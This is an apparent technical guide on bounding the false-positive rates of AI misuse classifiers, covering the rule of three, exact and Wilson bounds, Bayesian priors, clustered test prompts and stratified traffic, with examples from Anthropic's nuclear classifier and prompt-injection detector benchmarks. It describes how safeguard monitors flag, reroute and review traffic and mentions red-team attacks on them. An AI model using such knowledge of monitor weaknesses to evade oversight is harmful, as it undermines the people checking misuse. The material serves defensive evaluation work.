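# Estimating the false-positive rate of misuse classifiers that rarely fire

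## What counts as a false positive and how its rate is defined

A misuse classifier is an automated detector that labels a message, conversation or account as misuse or not. Companies that offer AI systems to the public, such as Anthropic (which develops Claude) and OpenAI (which develops ChatGPT), run these classifiers to catch requests for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. Most of their traffic is harmless, so a usable classifier has to fire rarely, which makes its mistakes hard to measure. A test on a few thousand harmless messages may produce no false alarms at all. The tester then has to calculate an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, which is the highest true rate at which that result would still be plausible. Before doing so, the tester has to define what counts as a mistake and what counts as a case.

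### From a score to an alarm

A classifier turns an input into a score, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. In a typical design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to estimate, after every token (a word or part of a word) of a chatbot's answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the score exceeds the threshold. Text that the user never typed can also set off an alarm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory.

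Some systems have more than one threshold, so anyone who quotes an alarm rate for them has to say which stage it describes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two detectors in series. The first scores all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second, which uses more compute, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines the verdict. During a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifier ran on real traffic but nobody acted on its verdicts, the first detector escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, a difference of a factor of 110.

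The consequences of an alarm vary, and a false-positive rate that is tolerable when the user gets a slightly weaker answer may be unacceptable when the user is banned. With Anthropic's Opus 5, a flagged request may go to an older, less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same approach for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, whose suspicious traffic went to the weaker GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists adding instructions to steer the answer, stopping the answer, issuing warnings and, in severe cases, terminating the account, with human review alongside the automated systems. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers may temporarily lose access if suspicious cybersecurity activity exceeds set thresholds.

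### Five rates from one table

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse, and a classifier produces these results (the counts are invented):

| | Misuse | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Five different rates come out of this one table:

| Rate | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
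| Base rate | misuse cases as a share of all cases | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Detection rate | share of misuse cases that set off an alarm | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of benign cases that set off an alarm | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
| Flag rate | share of all cases that set off an alarm | 1,089 / 100,000 = 1.09% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are correct | 90 / 1,089 = 8.3% |

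The phrase "1% false positives" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that a classifier flags 1% of benign requests, which is true of this one even though about 92% of its alarms are wrong. It can also mean that 1% of a classifier's alarms are wrong, a share statisticians call the false discovery rate. For a classifier with the same 90 correct alarms to have a false discovery rate of 1%, it could raise only about 0.9 false alarms among 99,900 benign requests. Because misuse is rare, its FPR would have to be roughly 0.0009%, some 1,100 times lower than this classifier's (own calculation).

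Writers also confuse the FPR with the flag rate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, an announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports a 60% drop in cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interventions per session, but interventions include correct alarms. In the table above, a 60% cut in false alarms with no change in correct ones would reduce all alarms by 55% (own calculation). The gap between the two percentages grows as the share of correct alarms rises.

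FPR alone is a poor measure of a classifier's quality. A classifier that never fires has an FPR of zero but catches no misuse. One that fires at random on one request in 2,000 has an excellent-looking FPR of 0.05%, but it also detects only 0.05% of misuse. Raising the threshold never increases either rate, so a developer willing to miss misuse can meet any FPR target. Cunningham and colleagues report their flag rate alongside red-teaming results, in which people paid to defeat the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. This result counts successful attacks rather than missed cases in ordinary traffic, so it is not a detection rate as defined in the table, but it does rule out the possibility that the classifier rarely fires because it cannot detect misuse.

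### The label: benign by whose standard?

Filling in the table requires knowing which requests belong in the "benign" column, and there are two standards for deciding this. Under a harm standard, a request is benign if the person behind it means no harm and does none. Under a policy standard, it is benign if it falls outside the categories the operator has decided to block. Dual-use requests, which are useful to both attackers and defenders, can be benign under one standard but not the other.

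In a post on the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They are also meant to block high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and exploit development, though both are routine work for security professionals. They allow low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, in many cases but block it in others. Benign use covers debugging, patching and security education, and Anthropic describes any blocks in this category as likely false positives.

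A request for an exploit from a penetration tester with a signed contract is harmless but still falls in a blocked category. How such requests are labelled can change the measured rates substantially, even when the classifier's verdicts stay the same. Suppose 1,000 of the 99,900 harmless requests in the table came from such professionals, and the classifier fired on 800 of them. Under the harm standard, the FPR is still 1%, precision 8.3% and the detection rate 90%. Under the policy standard, the classifier should have fired on all 1,000, so the FPR drops to 199 / 98,900, or 0.2%, precision rises to 82%, and the detection rate falls to 81% (own calculation).

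Anthropic mostly follows the policy standard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as alarms on out-of-scope content, including very likely benign requests that the company deliberately blocks as a safety margin, but not dual-use research. So a student's textbook question that triggers the classifier is a false positive, but a vaccine researcher's virology question that triggers it is not. The company's help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, lists biology among the areas with the lowest false-positive rates, but also advises professional biologists against relying on these models because so many of their queries would be blocked. These statements are consistent if blocks on dual-use research count as correct, but they would be hard to reconcile under a harm standard.

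A labeller cannot always tell from the text alone whether an alarm is a false positive. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a programme in which verified defenders can apply to have the blocks on dual-use work lifted, so the same request may be a correct alarm on one account and a false positive on another. Policy changes also affect the count. Anthropic attributes part of the 60% fall in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity false positives to a new rule that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities, so at least that part reflects a change in what the company permits rather than a more accurate classifier. A tester who wants comparable figures has to write down what counts as a false positive before counting, and apply the same definition to both versions.

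### The unit: message, session or account?

The second decision is what to count. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flags 0.05% of queries, which they call substantially lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for an earlier system. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.38% is a rise in refusals over 5,000 sampled conversations, each of which can contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the earlier design by query, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The newer system still improves on that rate, but by much less.

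The conversion between units is simple if alarms are independent. Let r be the probability that a request sets off an alarm, and m the number of requests in a session. One request passes quietly with probability 1 − r. All m of them pass quietly with probability (1 − r)^m. The share of sessions with at least one alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^m.

If the per-request false-positive rate r is 0.05%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 100 requests is 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 4.9%. The chance is 0.5% for a session of 10 requests and 39% for an account that sends 1,000 (own calculation). A rate that sounds negligible per request can therefore affect a large share of regular users.

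Real alarms are not independent, though. According to Anthropic's help page on Opus 5, a user who switches back after a fallback may trigger the safeguards again if the original request is still part of the conversation. If an account has many flagged requests, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on all its requests, whatever their subject. Users also return to the same subjects, as a toxicologist does to toxins. Such clustering does not change the rate per request but concentrates the alarms in fewer sessions. At a rate of 0.05% per request, 5% of 100-request sessions would be affected if every alarm fell in a different session, but only 0.05% if alarms came only in sessions where every request set one off (own calculation). Assuming independence gives a figure close to the top of that range. The average also hides the fact that clustered alarms affect a few people repeatedly.

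Converting in the other direction requires information that companies seldom publish. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a flag rate, because it includes correct alarms. If alarms are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.05% of requests at 100 requests per session and about 0.5% at 10 (own calculation). OpenAI's figures on users in distress are unrelated to misuse, but they give the rate of a rare signal both by user and by message. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, about 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages show signs of a condition such as psychosis or mania.

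The false-positive rate should be counted in units of whatever the alarm affects. The share of requests is a fair measure if an alarm reroutes a single request, but the tester should count accounts if it can lead to a ban. For some detectors, the design determines the unit. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries for signs of misuse that appear only across an account's activity as a whole, so a test on single messages cannot measure that system's error rate.

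### What a 95% upper bound claims

With label and unit fixed, a test needs a sampling model. The tester states a population of benign cases, for instance all harmless conversations on one service in one month, and draws n of them independently, each member of the population having the same chance of selection at every draw. The tester then runs the classifier, with its threshold already set, and counts the false alarms. If the classifier fires on a share p of the population, each draw produces a false alarm with probability p, and the number of false alarms K follows the binomial distribution:

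P(K = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of n. The unknown p is the false-positive rate.

Both parts of the model, the independent draws and the stated population, can fail in practice. Five thousand messages from fifty long conversations are not five thousand independent draws, because messages in a conversation share an author and a topic. If alarms cluster strongly within conversations, such a sample may hold little more information than fifty independent cases. A rate measured on one population may also differ on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

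A 95% upper bound converts the observed count k into a ceiling U on the rate. The standard method sets U to the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have a probability of exactly 5%. At any higher rate, a count that low would occur less than 5% of the time, so U is the largest rate that the test does not rule out at the 5% level. All later bounds are one-sided 95% upper bounds of this kind unless otherwise noted.

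The 95% means that over many repetitions of the test, the ceiling will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. If twenty teams test twenty classifiers this way, one of them on average may publish a ceiling that is too low, and no one could tell from the data which team it was. Saying that a single test gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below U is a different claim, which requires a prior view of which rates were plausible. U is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate. A classifier with a ceiling of 0.1% may have a true rate of 0.09% or 0.0001%, and testing a larger sample is the usual way to find out more. A larger sample does not correct bad labels, however. If one case in a thousand in the "benign" set is really misuse, a good classifier will fire on it, and the tester will wrongly count a false positive.

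## What a test with no false alarms shows

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on n benign cases and it never fires. If the true false-positive rate is p, this result has a probability of (1 − p)^n. The upper bound U is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is almost exactly −U, so

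U ≈ 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 300 benign cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate at about 1%. With 3,000 cases, the bound falls to about 0.1%.

The rule of three slightly overestimates the upper bound, so it is cautious, and the error matters only in very small tests. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a test of 10 cases, where the exact bound is 26% and the rule gives 30%. He considers the rule satisfactory for about 30 cases or more. The number 3 corresponds to 95% confidence. Iyer lists 2.3 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%, so a tester who wants the same bound at 99.9% confidence needs 2.3 times as many cases as at 95%.

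Doctors knew of the problem long before AI developers did, because surgeons and drug researchers often report complication rates of zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the formula whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

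*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits the 1983 article's example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. An agent as risky as the old one would also cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time (own calculation), so the result is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer. A developer who replaces a classifier with an FPR of 0.15% and gets no false alarms when testing the new version on 167 harmless messages has equally weak evidence of an improvement.

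### One alarm or more

If the classifier raises k false alarms in n cases, the bound comes from adding up the binomial probabilities of all counts up to k:

Σ C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

This is the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k = 0 the sum has one term, (1 − U)^n, and the formula reduces to the one above. For larger k, software finds U as the 95% point of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). Many statistics packages return a two-sided interval by default. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound, so it is somewhat higher than U.

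The Wilson interval, a common alternative to the exact method, uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution but computes the standard error at the candidate rate rather than the observed one. With no alarms, its upper end is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound and 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. The one-sided bound is therefore about 2.7 / n, compared with about 3 / n for the exact method.

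The table gives the bounds for tests of different sizes (own calculation):

| Benign cases | No alarms, exact | No alarms, Wilson | 1 alarm, exact | 5 alarms, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.63% | 4.66% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.27% | 0.47% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.027% | 0.047% | 0.105% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0027% | 0.0047% | 0.0105% |
| 1 million | 0.00030% | 0.00027% | 0.00047% | 0.00105% |
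| 10 million | 0.000030% | 0.000027% | 0.000047% | 0.000105% |

The size of the test matters much more than whether it produced any false alarms. One false alarm in 10,000 cases gives an upper bound of 0.047%, about a sixth of the bound from 1,000 cases with none. A developer who reports no false alarms from a small test may therefore have weaker evidence than one who reports a few from a large test.

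A published result makes it possible to compare the methods on real numbers. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, a program that scans "skills", the third-party add-ons that give AI agents new abilities, for malicious behaviour. The test set held 270 malicious and 270 benign skills. SkillFortify counted a skill as malicious if it reported at least one finding of medium severity or above. It caught 250 of the malicious skills and flagged none of the benign ones, and the paper gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0 to 1.4% for the false-positive rate. Other methods give the following upper limits for 0 of 270 (own calculation, except for the published figure):

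| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Textbook normal interval | 0% |
| Wilson, one-sided | 0.99% |
| Exact, one-sided | 1.10% |
| Rule of three | 1.11% |
| Exact, upper end of two-sided interval | 1.36% |
| Wilson, upper end of two-sided interval (published) | 1.40% |

The first row is plainly wrong. The textbook interval adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. When p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this collapse as one reason to avoid the method for small AI evaluations. The bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the test results, fails in the same way because every sample drawn from 270 zeros contains only zeros. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026)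 also warns against bootstrap intervals for small evaluations, based on Arawjo's own simulations.

Most of the difference between 1.10% and 1.40% comes from comparing a one-sided bound with a two-sided one. When both bounds are of the same type, the two better methods, Wilson and exact, nearly agree, and the choice between them depends on what the tester wants to guarantee. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because they consider the exact interval too wide. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Nominal 95% normal intervals did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, while Wilson intervals came close to their target. But their main experiment drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and a classifier that rarely fires has a rate close to 0.

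When a test produces no false alarms, the one-sided Wilson bound is slightly too low. A classifier with a true false-positive rate just above 0.99% would pass 270 benign cases without an alarm 6.8% of the time, and each time the Wilson bound would be below the true rate (own calculation). The exact bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. It is therefore safer for claiming that a rate is below some limit, and it is only slightly higher than the Wilson bound.

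Bhardwaj proves that a skill the analyser reports as safe cannot exceed its declared permissions, within the behaviour the analyser models. He points out that the lack of false alarms does not follow from this proof, since an analyser that errs towards suspicion should, if anything, produce more of them. A program generated the benign skills so that they contained nothing malicious, and he expects real skills, which routinely run other programs and contact the network, to be a harder test.

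### What a prior adds

To state a probability that the true rate is below U, a tester needs a prior, a probability distribution over the rates that seemed plausible before the test. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density at rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1). This prior acts like earlier data with a alarms in a + b cases. After k alarms in n new cases, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its 95th percentile is the upper bound.

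Two priors have a reputation for neutrality. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near both ends. For a test of 80 benign cases with no alarms, they give different answers (own calculation):

| | 95% upper bound | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 2.4% | 0.6% |
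| Exact bound, no prior | 3.7% | – |

The choice of prior matters here because the first parameter of the posterior, a + k, largely determines the posterior's shape near zero. When k is zero, this parameter equals a, which the tester chose before seeing any data, and halving a roughly halves the posterior mean. If the classifier had fired on 8 of the 80 cases, the parameter would be 9 or 8.5, depending on the prior, and the posterior means would be 11.0% and 10.5%.

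Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when the count is zero. They consider the uniform and Jeffreys priors unrealistic because both put half of their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would expect of a new contrast agent (or of a misuse classifier that has reached the testing stage). They recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they assume a prior mean equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both assumptions. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% point of the posterior is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

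The prior reduces the bound sixteenfold, though it carries only as much weight as 28 patients. If the prior is sound, the Bayesian bound is the better one, and a team has good reason to use it when deciding how to use its own classifier. But it is a poor basis for a public claim, because a developer with an optimistic prior could publish a very low bound after hardly any testing. Anyone who reports a Bayesian bound from a test without alarms should also report the prior and the exact bound.

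Winkler and colleagues also object to using an upper bound as an estimate in further calculations. Deliberately overstating the false-positive rate makes alarms look less trustworthy than they are, which is not cautious if it leads someone to ignore a correct one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related point about combined risks: adding their upper bounds overstates the total. Suppose two classifiers each pass a separate set of 300 benign cases without an alarm. Each has an upper bound of 1%, and adding the two gives an upper bound of 2% for the share of benign cases that set off either one. But if their rates added up to 2%, the chance of two clean tests would be about 0.98^300, or 0.2%. A direct calculation puts the bound on the sum at 1% (own calculation).

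### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that distinguishes concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude models, and the agency used that work to draw up a list of risk indicators that it could share with a private company, which Anthropic then turned into the classifier.

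The classifier was hard to test because the NNSA could not disclose classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples the NNSA provided. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and the two sides refined the system and repeated the process. Anthropic reports that the classifier labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false positives. It labelled the other 5.2% of those queries as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described that 5.2% as benign conversations labelled as harmful, but later corrected the story.

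The text of the announcement does not state how many prompts were benign, but the three percentages are enough to work out their share. Let h be the share of harmful prompts. The classifier got 94.8% of those right and all of the others, so

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962, which gives h = 0.038 / 0.052 = 0.73.

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful and 27% benign. Since the published percentages are rounded, the harmful share could be from 71% to 75%. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If it used exactly 300, about 80 were benign, and the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 3.7%.

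Because the counts must be whole numbers, the smallest test of more than 300 prompts that fits the rounded percentages would have 12 missed prompts, 312 to 320 prompts in total and 79 to 91 benign ones. That puts the upper bound on the false-positive rate at 3.2% to 3.7%. A larger test would lower the bound; 400 prompts would include about 108 benign ones and give 2.7%. These counts and bounds are inferred from published percentages, and Anthropic has not reported them. The bounds hold only if the reported results came from prompts that were not used to refine the classifier.

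Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty benign prompts are too few to support that conclusion. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of such discussions would have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80 (own calculation).

The classifier did produce false alarms in deployment, when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons, which were in the news because of events in the Middle East. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. Seen together and with more context, the conversations were recognisable as discussions of current events. The classifier still fired on them, so its own false-positive rate did not change. The review lowered the false-positive rate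 of the combined system, which is the rate that matters if nothing happens to a user before the review is complete.

These false alarms are consistent with the test result. If the true false-positive rate were 0.1%, a test of 80 benign prompts would produce no false alarms 92% of the time, and 100,000 benign conversations of the same kind would produce about 100 (own calculation). The synthetic prompts may also have included no news events, in which case even a much larger test of the same kind could have missed the problem.

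The deployment also provided some evidence about detection. During a routine exercise, Anthropic's red-teamers sent deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The 3.7% bound assumes that the 80 benign prompts are independent. Prompts that a company generates from a smaller set of examples are usually not independent, and neither are messages from the same conversation.

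Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose the tester writes m variants of each seed example, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's verdicts on two variants of the same seed. The variance of the observed rate is then larger than for independent cases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing by that factor gives the effective size:

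n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In an invented example, a test has 20 seeds with 4 variants each and a correlation of 0.5. The factor is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 80 prompts give as much information as 32 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3.7% to 8.9%. If variants of a seed always received the same verdict, only the 20 seeds would count, and the bound would be 13.9% (own calculation).

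The formula describes variance, so applying it to a test with no alarms is a rule of thumb. A full calculation needs a model of how the verdicts are correlated. Bowyer and colleagues use one in which each group of related questions has its own underlying rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. With the same 20 seeds and the same correlation, that model gives a bound of 7.0% (own calculation). Both methods give a bound roughly twice the one that ignores the grouping.

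If a test produced no alarms, the tester cannot estimate the correlation from the verdicts, because they are all identical. The tester has to assume a value or estimate it from the classifier's raw scores. Standard errors adjusted for clustering do not help, because they are also zero when there are no alarms. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only the Bayesian method that modelled the groups achieved its nominal coverage at every sample size.

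Testers of fingerprint readers and other biometric systems have dealt with the same problem for decades. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) warns that ten samples from each of a hundred people are not equivalent to one sample from each of a thousand. It advises testers to recruit as many people as possible before collecting several samples from each. For a misuse classifier, this means looking for more seeds before writing more variants. The paper also rejects artificially generated images as test material, partly because they favour systems that model the data the way the generator does. A similar bias could arise when one language model writes the benign prompts and a related one classifies them.

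### Planning the size of a test

A tester can also use the rule of three before a test to work out how many cases it needs. Showing that the false-positive rate is below a target t takes at least 3 / t independent benign cases without an alarm. That is 300 cases for 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05% for their system in production, and bringing the bound down to that level would take about 6,000 cases.

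These are minimum figures, and even a classifier that meets the target can easily fail a test of this size. If its true rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of passing with no false alarms. If its true rate is a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. Allowing one false alarm requires about 4.7 / t cases, 58% more, but raises that 74% to 92% (own calculation). For a target of 0.1%, that means about 4,740 cases instead of 3,000.

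The tester has to fix the number of permitted alarms in advance. Suppose a team plans for 3,000 cases, sees one alarm, and then extends the test to 4,740, hoping for no more. A classifier whose true rate is exactly 0.1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6% (own calculation). The team would still publish a 95% bound, but it would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

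Putting an upper bound on a rate takes far fewer trials than estimating it. Biometric testers estimate error rates using the rule of 30, which Mansfield and Wayman credit to Doddington. Under this rule, a test must produce at least 30 errors for testers to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. If 3,000 independent trials produce 30 errors, the observed rate is 1% and the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 1.3%.

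The rule follows from how counts of rare events vary. A count that averages K has a standard deviation of about √K, or 1/√K as a fraction of the count. Ninety per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so 30 errors give a margin of 1.645 / √30, or about 30%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. Mansfield and Wayman put the requirement at 11 errors for a margin of 50% and 260 for a margin of 10%.

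To plan a test that should produce about 30 false positives, the tester divides 30 by the expected false-positive rate (FPR). A classifier with an FPR of 0.1% needs 30,000 benign cases, ten times as many as the rule of three requires for a bound at the same level, and one with an FPR of 0.001% needs 3 million. Iyer warns against taking the rule of 30 to mean that testing should continue until 30 errors appear, because the size of the test then depends on chance and testers can't plan for it. He also notes that the rule has no mathematical justification when testers reuse the same people. The same is true of classifier tests that reuse the same seeds.

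## How the choice of benign examples changes the rate

A bound from a test applies only to the population from which the tester drew the cases, and a classifier has a different false-positive rate for each population. It may almost never fire on recipe questions, occasionally on coding help and often on essays about arms control. The rate for a whole service is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each kind of benign traffic is:

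FPR = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_m p_m,

where w_j is the share of benign traffic that belongs to kind j, and p_j is the FPR on that kind. Statisticians call the kinds strata. Two services can run the same classifier at the same threshold and have different FPRs, and a service's FPR can change overnight although nobody has touched the classifier.

The rate can also be low on average but high for a few users. Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard against using the model to develop competing ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's estimate that it affects about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of that traffic came from these organisations, and they used the model no more heavily than others, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests (own calculation).

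### Where the test cases come from

Testers can write or generate benign cases, take them from public chat logs, sample real traffic, or collect hard negatives, which are benign cases that resemble misuse. The choice can change the measured rate by more than a factor of ten. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, showed this for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text an AI system reads and can hijack an AI agent. They trained three detectors on the same data, one based on word frequencies and two on small language models called DistilBERT and DeBERTa, and ran them on benign prompts of different origins:

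| Benign prompts | Number | Word frequencies | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,848 | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Security-related, from public collections | 872 | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Security-related, written for the test | 600 | 33% | 48% | 48% |

The two security-related sets contain hard negatives, such as explanations of how prompt injection works. DeBERTa, the best of the three on ordinary prompts, fired about 25 times as often on the public hard negatives and 39 times as often on the written ones (own calculation). Bad labels do not explain the difference. Shire checked a sample of 200 hard negatives and found only 3 that were not clearly benign, and a second annotator, who did not know his labels, agreed on 199. A slightly higher threshold would not have helped much, because in one training run DeBERTa gave 32% of the hard negatives a score of at least 0.9 out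 of 1.

A test that finds no false positives can be misleading, as it was for a simple keyword matcher in the same study. The matcher's reported precision of 1.0 implies that it raised no false alarms on the 1,848 ordinary prompts, which would put the upper bound on its FPR at 0.16% (own calculation). But it fired on 337 of the 1,472 hard negatives, or 23%.

Synthetic prompts are cheap to produce, protect users' privacy and come with labels, since the tester decides what each prompt should be. They leave out whatever the tester did not think of, which may be why Anthropic's nuclear classifier passed its test and then fired on conversations about the news. They can also resemble the classifier's training data too closely. Shire and Kim retrained their detectors with 419 additional hard negatives, similar in style to the 600 they had written for the test. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on those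 600 fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on prompts from public collections it stayed at 31%. A developer who tested only on the written prompts would have missed the remaining false positives. Varying the number of extra training examples from 100 to 419 made no systematic difference to the rate on the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not test whether adding examples from public collections would have lowered it.

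Public chat logs contain wording that real people used, but they come from particular services at particular times. Shire and Kim applied the same topic filter to three public collections, and DeBERTa fired on 37% of the selected prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly. A rate measured on public data is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the collection. Even a large log may be a poor guide to a company's own traffic, as the gap between WildChat and production showed for Anthropic's systems. Chat logs also tend to lack the files, search results and program outputs that newer systems read, and format alone may affect the rate. When Shire and Kim put hard negatives into other formats, for example by wrapping them in code that programs use to exchange data, DeBERTa fired on 81% of them.

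A sample of real traffic has the right mix, at least for the period it comes from. But it is unlabeled, privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading it, and it contains few examples of rare kinds of conversation. To collect 80 conversations of a kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic, a tester has to search through about 80,000.

Hard negatives produce the most false alarms per test case, so they are best for finding a classifier's faults and comparing its versions. However, Shire and Kim warn that neither of their hard-negative rates predicts the FPR in deployment unless one knows how common security-related language is there. Using the weighted average, DeBERTa's FPR would be 1.5% if 1% of a service's benign traffic resembled the public hard negatives and the rest resembled the ordinary prompts, and 4.3% if 10% did. Hard negatives would cause half of all false alarms if they made up 3.8% of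 benign traffic (own calculation).

A sensible test therefore uses real traffic, or the closest available log, to estimate each stratum's share. It uses separate samples to estimate the FPR on each stratum, including rare strata that would barely appear in a random sample.

### Adding up the bounds

Suppose a tester divides a service's benign traffic into three strata: ordinary chat (95%), coding (4.9%) and nuclear policy (0.1%). The classifier raises no alarms on 20,000 ordinary chats, one on 2,000 coding conversations and none on 80 conversations about nuclear policy. The tester can calculate an upper bound on the false-positive rate for each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's share of traffic and add up the results.

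The three bounds need a higher confidence level than 95%. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the three is too low could be almost 15%. Splitting the permitted error three ways, with 1.67% for each stratum, keeps the total at or below 5%. For a stratum with no alarms, the bound becomes

U = 1 − (0.05/3)^(1/n) ≈ 4.1 / n,

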